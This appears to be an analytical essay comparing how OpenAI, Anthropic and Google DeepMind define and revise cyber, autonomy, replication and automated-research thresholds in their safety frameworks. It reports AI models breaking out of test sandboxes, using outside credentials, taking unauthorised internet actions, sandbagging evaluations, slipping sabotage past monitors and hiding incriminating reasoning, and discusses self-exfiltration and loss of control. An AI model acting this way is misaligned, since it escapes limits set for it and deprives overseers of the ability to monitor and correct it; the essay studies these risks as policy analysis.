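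The Critical threshold is far more demanding. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find "zero-day" flaws, which defenders don't yet know about, and turn them into working exploits of every severity against many hardened, critical systems. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a hardened target, given only a general goal.

In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution, as it had for biology with ChatGPT agent. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, monitored its use automatically, and limited the most advanced cyber uses to people who had verified their identity.

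Six months later, preliminary tests of Astra left OpenAI unable to rule out Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, so OpenAI acted before it reached a final judgement. It isolated the testing environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, protected the weights more strongly, and added monitoring for risky actions and signs of misalignment. It also paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI said that Astra played no part in the July breach of Hugging Face, and that it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's cyber abilities before release.

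OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI rated this model Critical too, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The news outlet CNA reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). OpenAI plans to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks.

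OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. These results fit the part of the Critical threshold about unknown flaws in hardened software. But OpenAI describes its researchers using the model, so the results don't show that it can find and exploit such flaws without human help. OpenAI may have other evidence that the model can, or it may again have chosen the higher rating as a precaution.

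OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed the release only of models that scored medium risk or below. A product that helps customers write exploits would be hard to fit under that limit, unless vetting the customers is enough to lower the score by two levels. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI can release the model if it judges the safeguards sufficient. Cyber therefore remains a formal domain, but OpenAI's commitment on it has become more permissive.

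### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind started with two cyber thresholds in 2024. One was for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. The other was for models that could let an amateur carry out a sophisticated and severe attack, for example on critical infrastructure. Version 3.0 of its framework has a single threshold, for models that help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.

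OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, which testers can try to observe directly. Google DeepMind's thresholds also require estimating who would use the model's help, what they could have done without it, and how well the victims would defend themselves. The two companies could therefore test the same model, get the same scores and still disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold.

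In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber, as Gemini 3 Pro had before it, but did not provide enough help to reach the Critical Capability Level. As with manipulation, the company's framework has no Tracked Capability Level for cyber, so it sets no intermediate standard for a model that has passed the alert threshold and keeps improving.

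### How cyber left Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's wording on cyber has changed only twice, as the table shows.

| Version | Took effect | What it said about cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | No threshold; an example in a rough sketch of a later safety level |
| 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 | October 2024 to May 2025 | "Cyber Operations" under ongoing assessment, with no threshold |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No threshold and no ongoing assessment |
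| 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 | April to July 2026 | The same as 3.0 |

In version 2.2, Anthropic defined the capability as "the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, and running large, hard-to-detect network intrusions. Anthropic promised to consult experts, test its models before or after release, and record any notable results alongside its capability reports. It also said it would consider tiered access or phased releases for models with advanced cyber abilities.

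Anthropic said it had not set a threshold for cyber risk because it did not yet know where the threshold should be or which safeguards it should require. It also thought strong safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. In the same document, Anthropic justified its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons partly by saying it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset the danger. It therefore treated the two domains differently largely because it thought defences were more likely to keep up with cyber threats.

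Anthropic said it would use the assessments to decide the thresholds and safeguards in a future version of the policy. It then removed the entry in version 3.0, the next major revision, without announcing a result. Williams and Freund point out that cyber had never been a formal category, so Anthropic did not remove a binding safeguard. They found no explanation for the removal, but they guess that Anthropic no longer thought a cyber catastrophe likely, as they also guessed about nuclear weapons.

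No later version up to 3.4 restored the entry. In version 3.1, Anthropic made the threshold for automated AI research more precise but added nothing on cyber. Anthropic's summaries of versions 3.2 and 3.3 describe changes to outside review, novel chemical and biological weapons, and updates on individual models. Version 3.4 still lists the same four thresholds, none for cyber. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists changes to the policy since the previous report, and none of those concern cyber either.

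The omission also affects what Anthropic must disclose. Under version 3.4, if a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, Anthropic must publish an analysis of it within 30 days. A large jump in hacking ability would not trigger this duty on its own, though Anthropic could still discuss cyber risk voluntarily.

### Claude Mythos Preview

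Tests of Mythos Preview soon showed how much the assessment might have mattered. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where evaluators can safely watch an attack. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a full attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and in 6 of 10 in May.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the success rate doubled, since a difference of that size could easily be chance. But even the April result shows that the model could sometimes carry out a long attack from beginning to end. That is much closer to the "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" in version 2.2 than answering questions about hacking is. A simulated network doesn't have a security team that has spent years learning its weaknesses, so the results probably apply more to poorly defended organisations than to the best-defended ones.

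Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. Between April and July, partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities were rated critical or high severity.

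### Controls outside the policy

In October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers and loosens the automatic blocks on Anthropic's models for approved security professionals.

| Tier | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams protecting their own systems, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming vulnerabilities |
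| Red Team Access | Internal and government red teams and security testing firms, but not individuals | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks |
| Specialized Access | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers | The fewest blocks of any tier |

Anthropic reviews applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government. Even at the Red Team level, Anthropic blocks actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware. It requires participants to let it keep data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt until a new storage system is ready.

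Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges that involve planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyber operation. Without special access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. The safeguards therefore blocked much of what the model could do. Someone who splits an attack into innocent-looking requests would be a harder test.

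Anthropic now sells one underlying model in two versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the broadly available version, Fable 5.2, blocks requests for penetration testing and exploit writing and passes them to an older model. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to a verification programme to use it. However, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product without joining the programme.

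In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than the previous version. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that most of the requests no longer blocked were harmless. That may well be true, because legitimate security work can look a lot like an attack. If cyber were a formal domain with a required standard of protection, Anthropic would have had to show that the new safeguards still met it.

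These access programmes are designed to limit misuse by people, but Anthropic's models have also attacked real systems during safety tests. On 30 July, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and other systems. It blamed a testing environment that a third party had misconfigured. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks. The company also built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

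Misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation. In August, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that was supposed to give it internet access. Later models seem better behaved. In more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off environment), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox 39% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. But Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was in a test, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use.

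### Do these controls answer the critics?

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticises Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop in version 3 of the policy. He also objects to the company's separate compliance framework, which he says is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. That point matters for cyber because the July incidents involved testing rather than customers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, includes his argument and a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei's examples of costly decisions in favour of safety include delaying Mythos.

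The Mythos delay is good evidence that Anthropic takes cyber risk seriously. It held back a valuable product when its policy did not require it to, and the post acknowledges that decisions like this cost the company a lot. The delay also fits version 3.1, which clarified that Anthropic could pause development whenever it thought appropriate, even if the policy did not require a pause.

However, Amodei's example is about conduct and doesn't address Calvin's criticism, which is about obligations. Anthropic restricted Mythos voluntarily and could lift the restrictions. If it opened Mythos 5.2 to everyone, it might break its agreements with governments or customers, but it would not cross any cyber threshold in its policy. Before opening GPT-6 Cyber to everyone, OpenAI would have to judge that its safeguards were still sufficient for a Critical model. OpenAI makes that judgement itself, so the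 difference isn't enormous, but outsiders could at least compare its decision with a published standard.

The two companies' products are similar, which makes the difference in their policies harder to justify. Both give their strongest cyber models to vetted customers, block risky requests from everyone else, and expand access as they gain confidence. Anthropic mentioned tiered access in version 2.2 and built it within 18 months. It could add the programme to its policy without changing much of what it does.

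### Reasons for leaving cyber out

The best argument for treating cyber differently from biology is that attackers and defenders need much the same skills. A model that finds a flaw in Firefox helps whoever learns of the flaw first, and Mozilla can send a fix to millions of people. People can't be made immune to a new pathogen that quickly. A rule that kept cyber models from everyone could leave software less safe, especially if a less careful developer soon released a similar model.

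But finding flaws helps defenders only if they can fix them in time. In November, Anthropic announced that from January 2027 it would publish serious vulnerabilities 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) explains that the old deadline was based on the assumption that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. Anthropic thinks this is no longer true, because a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. It also hasn't yet disclosed some serious flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago. Repairs now seem slower than discovery, and some, such as changes to critical infrastructure or internet protocols, will take longer than 30 days.

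A model's value to cyber defenders bears on who should get it first. A cyber threshold can allow release but require the developer to give defenders a head start, vet customers and watch for misuse, which is roughly what OpenAI does for Critical models.

Another reason to leave cyber out is that people can often recover from an attack, for example by restoring data from backups, whereas deaths in an epidemic are permanent. The record so far supports this view. A White House assessment put the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 attack often described as the costliest in history, at more than $10 billion. That is far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and even further from the catastrophes Anthropic had in mind in version 3.0.

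Anthropic does not seem to believe cyber harm is always recoverable, though. In its June 2026 proposal for regulation, it counted offensive cyber operations among the risks that are hard to reverse. Its Specialized Access tier exists because an attack on a power grid or an interbank network could kill people or disrupt markets. Past attacks are also a poor guide to what happens when attackers no longer need many skilled people, which is the change OpenAI describes in its High threshold.

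Cyberattacks can also make the other risks worse. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers protect model weights from theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards against biological weapons. A model that helps attackers break into computer systems makes the weights harder to protect. This would be a good reason to track models' hacking ability even if no cyberattack were catastrophic in itself, and the same reasoning applies to AI self-improvement.

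The difficulty of setting a cyber threshold was a fair reason for caution in 2024, but it is now a weak one. Eight other developers have written cyber thresholds, and testing has improved much. On Anthropic's own test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, for example, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%. Such scores are still hard to turn into an estimate of harm, and once a model scores near the maximum, a test will soon stop distinguishing between models. But biological tests have the same problems, and Anthropic kept the biological domain.

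A more practical objection to a formal cyber domain is that a strict threshold might have encouraged Anthropic to play down what Mythos could do. Under Anthropic's old structure, crossing a threshold could require expensive protections or even a pause. Williams and Freund report the company's view that this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. Version 3.0 largely removed that problem by turning the most expensive measures into recommendations. Anthropic could have done the same for cyber and promised only vetted access, monitoring and published test results. That is a smaller commitment than OpenAI's, but it would have covered the abilities that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos.

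## What happened to the autonomy domain?

In the first frameworks, autonomy was a catch-all category for harm a model might do without human direction. A model might copy itself onto other computers, earn money to keep running, or build its own successor. By May 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a threshold for some version of this danger. All three have since split up the category. Each now has a formal threshold for automated AI research, and none has a separate one for autonomous replication. Their commitments on deception and sabotage vary a good deal in strength.

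### How OpenAI divided "model autonomy"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels of model autonomy. At low, a model could take single steps when told to. At medium, it could carry out a series of steps and obtain resources, for example by renting a server or completing a paid job on the freelance site Fiverr. At high, it could do open-ended machine learning work in a production codebase, of a kind that would be a significant step towards improving itself. OpenAI's example was a code change that trains a new model to be better at editing code.

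A model could reach the critical level in several ways. It might survive and copy itself "in the wild" with minimal instructions, earning enough to cover its own costs. It might self-exfiltrate, which means copying its own weights out past the security then in use. Or it might do AI research without human help, such as finding and confirming a method that gets twice as much out of the same computing power. OpenAI thought that a model able to escape or copy itself would be very hard to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down. OpenAI also feared that a model able to do research alone could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement makes the system better at finding the next.

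OpenAI grouped these abilities because each requires a model that can act on its own. It also said it wanted a compact list of categories. The grouping caused little trouble while models were weak. OpenAI tested GPT-4o on tasks such as loading an open-source language model through a cloud account and building a proxy for OpenAI's API as part of a fraud. GPT-4o scored 0% on the full tasks, even with the relevant tools, and OpenAI rated it low risk for autonomy.

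As models grew stronger, a single autonomy score would have hidden more, because a model might speed up research inside OpenAI long before it could support itself outside. In April 2025, OpenAI split the category. It argued that self-improvement needed different tests from the rest of the category and posed a distinct risk, a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track. It considered the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication too immature for a Tracked Category. It also created Research Categories for sandbagging and for undermining safeguards.

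| Ability | Place in the 2023 framework | Place since April 2025 | OpenAI's planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up or automating AI research | Model autonomy, high or critical | Tracked Category | Strong security at High; at Critical, no further development until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards |
| Acting for a long time without direction | Model autonomy | Research Category | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High in a Tracked Category |
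| Surviving and copying itself | Model autonomy, critical | Research Category | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | No separate entry | Research Category | Find a test that overcomes it, or assume the model is stronger than it looks |
| Undermining safeguards, for example by colluding with the models that monitor it | Deception tests, under persuasion | Research Category | Show that the safeguards still hold, if the model is High in a Tracked Category |

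OpenAI also raised the threshold for the part of the autonomy domain it kept. In 2023, a model could reach high by doing one kind of advanced engineering work. Now its effect must equal that of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The consequences of a high score are also lighter. It used to block release until safeguards brought it down. For High in self-improvement, the only specific measure OpenAI now lists is strong security, although its general rule about adequate safeguards before release still applies. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* had already called the 2023 threshold for high autonomy too high, and warned that "all could be lost" if OpenAI got the critical levels wrong.

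OpenAI has not yet reported a model at the new level. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classifies Astra as Critical in cybersecurity but below High in self-improvement. A model can break into well-protected systems unaided and still not count as a good research assistant because the cyber threshold describes a skill, while the self-improvement threshold describes an effect on a whole company, which also depends on how people use the model and what else slows them down.

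The cyber domain still covers some of the old autonomy concern. OpenAI points out that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could get past the sandboxes and monitoring it relies on to manage every other risk. A model rated High in cybersecurity therefore needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI can use it internally on a large scale.

### Anthropic's route from replication to research

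Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards if a model showed early signs of being able to replicate autonomously. The benchmark was work that would take an expert two to eight hours, and the policy listed some placeholder test tasks. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had switched to better tasks without updating the policy, though one reading of the policy required an update.

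Version 2.0, issued the same month, replaced the replication threshold with one for automated AI research. In March 2025, Anthropic split that threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth in computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods.

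In February 2026, version 3.0 returned to a single research threshold and added one for high-stakes sabotage, in which a misaligned model abuses the access and trust people have given it. This changed when Anthropic has to examine misalignment. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" when a model crossed AI R&D-4, identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Tying this document to research ability made some sense, because a model that does a junior researcher's job would have plenty of chances to interfere with the company's work, but a model that reviewed code or managed servers could have such chances without being a good researcher. A separate sabotage threshold fits those cases better, although Anthropic mostly promises disclosure there, as described earlier.

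### Google DeepMind and the hidden model

Google DeepMind's 2024 autonomy threshold was also about replication. It covered models that could acquire resources by themselves and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced this with a section on deceptive alignment, which described two levels of "instrumental reasoning" only as illustrations. The term refers to a model's ability to work out what would help it reach a goal, which could include hiding its behaviour from the people overseeing it.

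In April 2026, Google DeepMind turned the idea into a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is a model's ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is its ability to discover and use details of the setting it is running in. A model reaches the level if it has enough of both that, without additional protections, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

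The wording closely follows the lower of the old instrumental reasoning levels, but Google DeepMind must now respond when a model reaches the new level. It must assess the risk periodically, including the risk from important internal uses. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

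Google DeepMind classes the possible harm at this level, losing human control, as "significant" rather than "severe", so it does not require the safety case it would for a Critical Capability Level. It says the level marks the point where misalignment risks may begin to arise, and that these risks could become severe once models can also accelerate or automate AI research.

### Is a model that copies itself dangerous?

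The best case for treating replication as secondary is that it wouldn't in itself cause harm on the scale that frameworks cover. A model that rents servers, installs copies of itself and pays the bills would be alarming, but any harm on that scale would come from something else the copies did, such as hacking or helping to make a weapon. Developers already have thresholds for many of those abilities. A weak model that escaped would also have to compete with better models for paid work while hosting companies tried to remove it.

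Replication takes away a remedy that developers rely on in every other domain, which is withdrawing a dangerous model. OpenAI can withdraw a model from ChatGPT if it finds out that the model is dangerous, but it can't withdraw copies that it can't find. A replication threshold would therefore protect a developer's ability to correct mistakes in the other domains, including mistakes in its own tests.

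OpenAI accepted an indirect argument of this kind for self-improvement, which it tracks because faster progress would make other risks harder to manage. It's hard to see why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to replication. Calling the threat model for replication immature isn't enough to justify the difference, because OpenAI's narrow definition, described earlier, excludes the scenarios that would be easiest to study.

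Securing model weights closes part of the gap. Google DeepMind notes that its measures against weight theft also guard against a model exfiltrating itself, and OpenAI requires strong security at the High threshold in every Tracked Category. But a company's internal security doesn't help once someone has stolen the weights or a developer has published them.

### Why automated research took over

Automated research doesn't injure anyone directly either, but developers worry about what it could lead to. Google DeepMind calls it a cross-cutting risk that could reduce society's overall ability to manage AI. Someone with enough computing power and a stolen model that could automate research might quickly build systems far more capable than any that DeepMind's other thresholds describe. OpenAI fears that its oversight would fall behind and that people could lose control of the system.

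This danger also differs from replication in that a company would automate its research on purpose, to get better models sooner, whereas a model would escape despite its developer's precautions. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to AI systems that increasingly help improve their successors. He favours continuing to develop them with stronger oversight, and coordinated slowdowns where necessary.

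Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as writing in September 2026 that fully autonomous AI development "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. OpenAI also warned that people could lose practical control of AI development as AI took over more of the work. This could happen gradually, without any model breaking out of containment.

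Automated research is also easier for a developer to judge than most misuse. In biology or hacking, an attacker may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the developer put into testing them. Google DeepMind doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into machine learning research than it does. It can therefore consider whether its own research is speeding up, as well as the results of formal tests.

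The thresholds that the three companies have settled on are far from interchangeable.

| Threshold | What a model has to do | Acceleration required | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Have the effect of a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, compared with 2024 | None stated | Strong security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, for several months | Fivefold, on the second route | No further development until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards |
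| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Twofold | Central logs of critical AI development; stricter measures recommended for the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | No figure | Security level 3 recommended |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | None stated | Security level 4 recommended |

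OpenAI's example of Critical progress is a jump like the one from its reasoning model o1 to the successor, o3, in only four weeks. Anthropic's twofold standard would be met well before OpenAI's fivefold one if the two companies measured progress the same way. Under Google DeepMind's cost condition, a model that could replace a research team at ten times the price wouldn't cross the automation threshold, although a rich company or government might be willing to pay.

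### Working through "two years of progress in one"

Anthropic's threshold in version 3.0 was for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers soon noticed that this could mean either doubling the speed of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, about five weeks later, Anthropic specified that it meant the speed of progress in AI capabilities overall.

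The two readings can give quite different results. Suppose, for illustration, that half of each year's progress comes from extra computing power and half from better research. If AI doubled research output and nothing else changed, total progress would rise by 50%. Research output would have to triple for total progress to double. On these numbers, a company's researchers could be twice as productive and the company could still be well short of Anthropic's threshold.

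To apply the threshold, Anthropic needs a measure of progress that works for both 2018 and today. In version 2.2 it used effective compute for the higher research level. It estimated average growth of about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one would mean roughly a 1,000-fold increase (35 × 35). The newer wording refers to capabilities, which have no such unit. Most tests that were difficult for models in 2018 are useless now, and an index built from newer tests has to be joined to the old ones. The choice of method could easily change whether the threshold is met.

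Anthropic then has to work out how much of any acceleration AI caused. Progress might double because a company bought many more chips or hired many more people. A fair estimate would compare actual progress with what the same staff and computers would have produced without AI, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic could run trials in which some teams work without its best models, but if those teams had already reorganised their work around AI, their results would be a poor estimate of what they would have produced without it.

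Timing is also a problem, because a full year of doubled progress would be convincing evidence but would come only after the acceleration that the threshold is supposed to warn about. A few months' data would come sooner, but one unusually good model could distort it. OpenAI's Critical threshold handles this somewhat better because it pairs a lagging indicator (the speed of progress) with a leading one (a superhuman research agent) that could appear first.

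The entry-level threshold that Anthropic gave up depended on whether a model could do everything a new researcher does, which staff could test on samples of that work. A model might pass and still have a modest effect on progress if senior judgement or computing power were the bottleneck. Conversely, a model that needed frequent correction, and so couldn't replace even a junior researcher, might make experienced researchers so much faster that progress doubled.

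On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold. It also acknowledged, as it had in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had committed to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the February announcement.

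Two weeks later, version 3.0 took effect without the entry-level threshold. The timing looks bad, because Anthropic dropped a threshold that its models were close to crossing and kept one that they would probably reach later. In its favour, the company was already producing the kind of misalignment analysis that crossing the dropped threshold would have required, and a threshold that depends on staff opinion is a weak basis for a serious commitment. But the new threshold needs at least as much judgement to apply. It follows the danger more closely than the old one, though it gives less warning.

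### Did OpenAI demote deception too early?

The critics' best evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests of Astra. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it could sometimes get acts of sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. Astra also controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in that reasoning.

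These results make the other findings on Astra less certain. OpenAI concluded that Astra falls below High in self-improvement based on scores that the model could have deliberately lowered without being noticed. Nothing suggests that Astra did this. No level of sandbagging would by itself require OpenAI to delay a release.

OpenAI's fallback against sandbagging is a conservative upper bound, which can change a result considerably. In a biology test of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored about 63%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%, above the 80% level it uses as a warning sign. This was possible because OpenAI can detect refusals, but a sandbagging model would give plausible wrong answers, and nobody would know which of them to count as correct.

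OpenAI replies that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests where it told the model to evade. It found no sign that Astra hides secret reasoning inside ordinary text. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

A LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, calls a model that misbehaves less often but hides it better "exactly the scary combination". The worry is reasonable because the number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the monitors catch. If the monitors caught, hypothetically, 80% of it in one model and 40% in the next, flags would halve even if the two models behaved equally badly. Astra may well be better behaved. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to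 acknowledge that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

A better defence of OpenAI is that its Research Categories have had practical effects. It has treated leading models as High in biology since July 2025, which is enough to trigger the report on misalignment safeguards. For Astra, besides the isolation and monitoring described earlier, OpenAI let staff stop the model's work and required alignment tests before employees could use it. The new monitoring has an overhead of about 20% of computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a similar combination of sandboxes, alignment tests and monitoring as its general approach from training to release.

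That is a serious effort on risks that have no threshold of their own, but OpenAI adopted much of it after its agents broke into Hugging Face and after it found that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The framework required OpenAI to protect against a misaligned Astra because the model was good at hacking. A model as good as Astra at deceiving its overseers, but below High in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement, would have triggered none of these requirements. Frontier models are unlikely to have that profile now, so the gap is mostly theoretical, but the protection still depends on a model's capabilities in other domains.

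The case for restoring replication is weaker. Astra's results concern concealment and sabotage, which a model could carry out from inside OpenAI without earning money or copying itself, so they are a good reason to set a threshold for deception first.

OpenAI could write one without a precise measurement. Pachocki says it is becoming harder to determine exactly how capable a model is, and Google DeepMind's tracked level already allows for that, since a model reaches it when the company can't rule out the danger. A model that can evade its developer's internal monitors when told to would be hard to place below that level.

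## How are the policies revised, and what sets off a revision?

The companies that must follow these frameworks also write them and decide when to change them. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, no outsider has to approve the addition or removal of a risk domain. The companies differ mainly in how clearly they explain who decides and how fully they disclose changes.

### Who can change the scope?

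OpenAI describes its revision procedure in the most detail. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on a proposed change to the framework, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Model releases go through the same steps. The company's leadership appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms. That is normal for an internal committee, but it makes the group a weak check on a chief executive who wants to narrow the framework.

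OpenAI promises to review its framework at least once a year, but the review need not lead to an update, and OpenAI has not committed to publishing the outcome. It also does not promise to notify or consult the public before changing the framework.

Google DeepMind also reviews its framework at least once a year, and promises to do so earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, "has been materially undermined". The review covers both adequacy and adherence, and the company may then change its risk domains and capability levels. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version, but Google DeepMind doesn't name them or explain whether they can reject it. The GovAI commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin. It points out that outside parties take part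 only "as needed", and that Google DeepMind doesn't explain when that would be or what information they would receive.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's public page of updates does not list who approved the later versions. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. These powers do not cover the policy's list of domains, so a reviewer could criticise Anthropic for leaving out cyberattacks, for example, but could not restore them to the list.

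Outsiders have some informal influence. Anthropic issued version 3.1 of its policy after readers noticed two unclear passages in version 3.0. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Their findings might lead OpenAI to track a new risk, but choosing risk domains is not part of the assessors' job.

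Developers also rarely give advance notice. On Anthropic's page, the entry explaining each new version since 2.0 has the same date as the version itself. The public therefore learned of version 3.0 on the day it took effect and could not object to its contents beforehand.

### The versions so far

The table lists the published versions of the three frameworks and what each did to the list of domains.

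| Date | Version | Effect on the list of domains |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Started with catastrophic misuse and autonomous replication |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI beta | Started with cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | Started with autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Replaced replication with automated AI research; put cyber under assessment |
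| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Widened biosecurity to CBRN; replaced autonomy with deceptive alignment |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | No change; added a second CBRN threshold and split the research threshold in two |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Dropped persuasion; moved nuclear and radiological risks to research; split up autonomy |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | No change |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Added harmful manipulation |
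| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Dropped nuclear and radiological risks and the cyber assessment; added high-stakes sabotage |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | No change; clarified the research threshold |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Merged misalignment with machine learning research |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | No change |
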